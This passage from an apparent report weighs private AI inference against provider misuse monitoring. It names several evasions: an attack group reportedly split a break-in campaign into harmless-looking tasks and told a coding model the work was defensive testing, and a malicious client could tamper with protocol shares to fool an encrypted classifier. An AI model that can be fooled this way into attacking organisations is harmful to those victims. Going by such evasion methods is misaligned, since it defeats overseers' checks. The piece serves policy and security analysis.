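Outside review did not prevent either incident. Volunteers who examined NEAR AI's published software had warned in August about part of the weakness but missed the rest. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, also missed a flaw that could have let insiders at Venice, a reseller, read supposedly encrypted answers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these providers use, a 2025 review of a shared component. Apple and Google have more resources for this work, so the record of small providers may be a poor guide to theirs.

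Yaluhin compared five families of methods on performance, output quality, and how well their security assumptions fit a real deployment. No family meets more than two of these criteria. Cryptographic protocols are too slow. TEEs are fast and leave the output unchanged, but every TEE scheme in the survey fails to address side channels, such as timing and power use, and the hardware is especially vulnerable to them. ChainSafe's summary gives a slowdown of 10 to 1,000 times for cryptography. This is much lower than Das and colleagues' range of 1,000 to 100,000 times and does not fit the timings for large models.

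### What monitoring catches

Almost all the ways providers look for misuse involve reading prompts and answers. The simplest is a classifier, a smaller model that blocks suspect requests or answers in real time. Anthropic tested such classifiers in early 2025 with 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden information out of a model. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% and increased computation by 23.7%.

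Some misuse becomes visible only over many requests. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. The group divided the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless, and told the model that the work was defensive testing. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, then spent ten days tracing its extent, banning accounts and notifying victims. A few months before the November report, it had described a criminal who used the same tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

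These are the provider's own accounts of cases that it caught. We can't tell from them how many it missed, or how much of the work it could have done with automated signals, without anyone reading the conversations. Investigators had to find out who the victims were as well as reach a verdict, and they used the content for both. The same kind of monitoring helps a model's owner notice distillation.

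Anthropic says it keeps the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks that span several requests. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at some risk, but considered it essential. OpenAI agrees that such attacks are a danger. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

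### Letting only machines read

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system in which software, rather than staff, reads a customer's conversations and looks for patterns across related requests. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under keys that the customer controls. When the system finds a problem, OpenAI's staff learn only the type of activity and its severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more, for example to appeal. The exception is images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these and has people review them, because US law requires it to report such material.

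Anthropic has since moved in the same direction with its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let a business keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, use its own keys and fully automate the review. Each part is optional, and customers pay their cloud company for the storage, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cites "substantial evidence" of misuse as its reason for monitoring, and that a flagged conversation goes to a reviewer on the customer's own staff.

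Having the customer review the alerts suits a bank that wants to know whether an employee is misusing the model. It works less well if the customer is the attacker. Under OpenAI's system, the provider would at least receive the category and severity, and could close the account.

Automated checks can also run inside a TEE. Anderson and colleagues describe how Google's service already uses a separate protected server to filter the model's responses for compliance with Google's policies and for copyrighted text. Duddu and He use a similar monitor to catch and reword answers that would reveal one party's secrets to another.

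Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that such systems can improve both safety and privacy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a provider must be able to change its classifiers quickly when a new kind of misuse appears, and each change alters the program whose fingerprint clients trust.

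### Running the check under encryption

None of this carries over directly to two-party computation (2PC), in which the owner's software cannot read the query either. The parties would have to run the classifier inside the protocol, as another private network, and add its result to the agreed output. The owner would then learn only whether the conversation was flagged.

Published timings for private inference suggest roughly how much time and data the check would need. With BumbleBee and a classifier the size of BERT-base, checking a 300-token answer in three pieces would take about eight minutes and 19 GB, at 2.6 minutes and about 6.4 GB per piece. Producing that answer with LLaMA-7B would take about 40 hours, so a classifier that added 23.7% to the computation, as Anthropic's did, would add about nine and a half hours. Anyone who could manage private inference could therefore probably manage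 the check too.

Trust is a bigger obstacle than computing time. Most of the fast protocols assume that the client follows the rules, but someone planning a cyberattack probably won't. Such a client could tamper with its shares so that the classifier and the model received different inputs. The protocol would need protection against malicious clients, and little such protection exists yet for two-party language models. Systems that use only HE have a further problem, because the client holds the key and would have to decrypt the classifier's result for its own query.

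Checking across conversations is harder still, because the parties would have to keep an encrypted history and repeatedly run it through the classifier. OpenAI also worries about people who coordinate across several accounts, and comparing their requests would mean computing on data that different clients had encrypted under different keys. Anthropic's investigators could not have learned from a one-bit verdict which thirty organisations to look into.

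In 2021, Apple proposed a check of this general kind for photographs. Before uploading pictures, iPhones would have compared them with fingerprints of known child abuse images, using a cryptographic protocol that hid the result of each comparison. Apple could have opened the matching pictures only once an account had about 30 of them. This task is much simpler than judging a conversation, because it only involves finding copies of known images. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022 because security researchers and civil liberties groups objected to it, not because of the cryptography.

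### The case for hiding queries anyway

Many of those objections also apply to AI services. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and colleagues argued that a scanning system built to find one kind of content can be repurposed to find others, and that the people it scans have no good way to find out. A classifier that flags attempts to make weapons could be retrained to flag criticism of a government. Running the classifier under encryption would make such a change harder to detect, since an owner that keeps its model's weights secret would keep the classifier's weights secret too.

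Private messages raise a separate problem because when one member of a group chat asks for a summary, the other members' messages also go to the server. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue that even when the provider uses TEEs, AI features conflict with the assumption that only the people in a secure conversation can read it.

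People other than the provider can also gain access to stored prompts. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. The order lasted until September and did not affect business customers whose prompts OpenAI had never stored. A court order or a theft can expose users' data despite a company's privacy policy, unless the company never held the data in readable form.

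Providers also have a commercial reason to offer stronger privacy. Huang, Zhao and colleagues mention that JPMorgan, Citi and Goldman Sachs restricted their employees' use of chatbots. Kerner reports that by September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both in public disputes over what customer data their systems had accessed and kept. When announcing Private Inference, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that stronger privacy would make the best models useful for much more work.

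However, providers have caught attacks by reading prompts. How much protection this monitoring adds depends partly on what an attacker could do without a hosted model. Anyone can download an open model and run it without a provider monitoring it, so monitoring matters most for hosted models that are clearly more capable than the downloadable ones. Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule for these more capable models.
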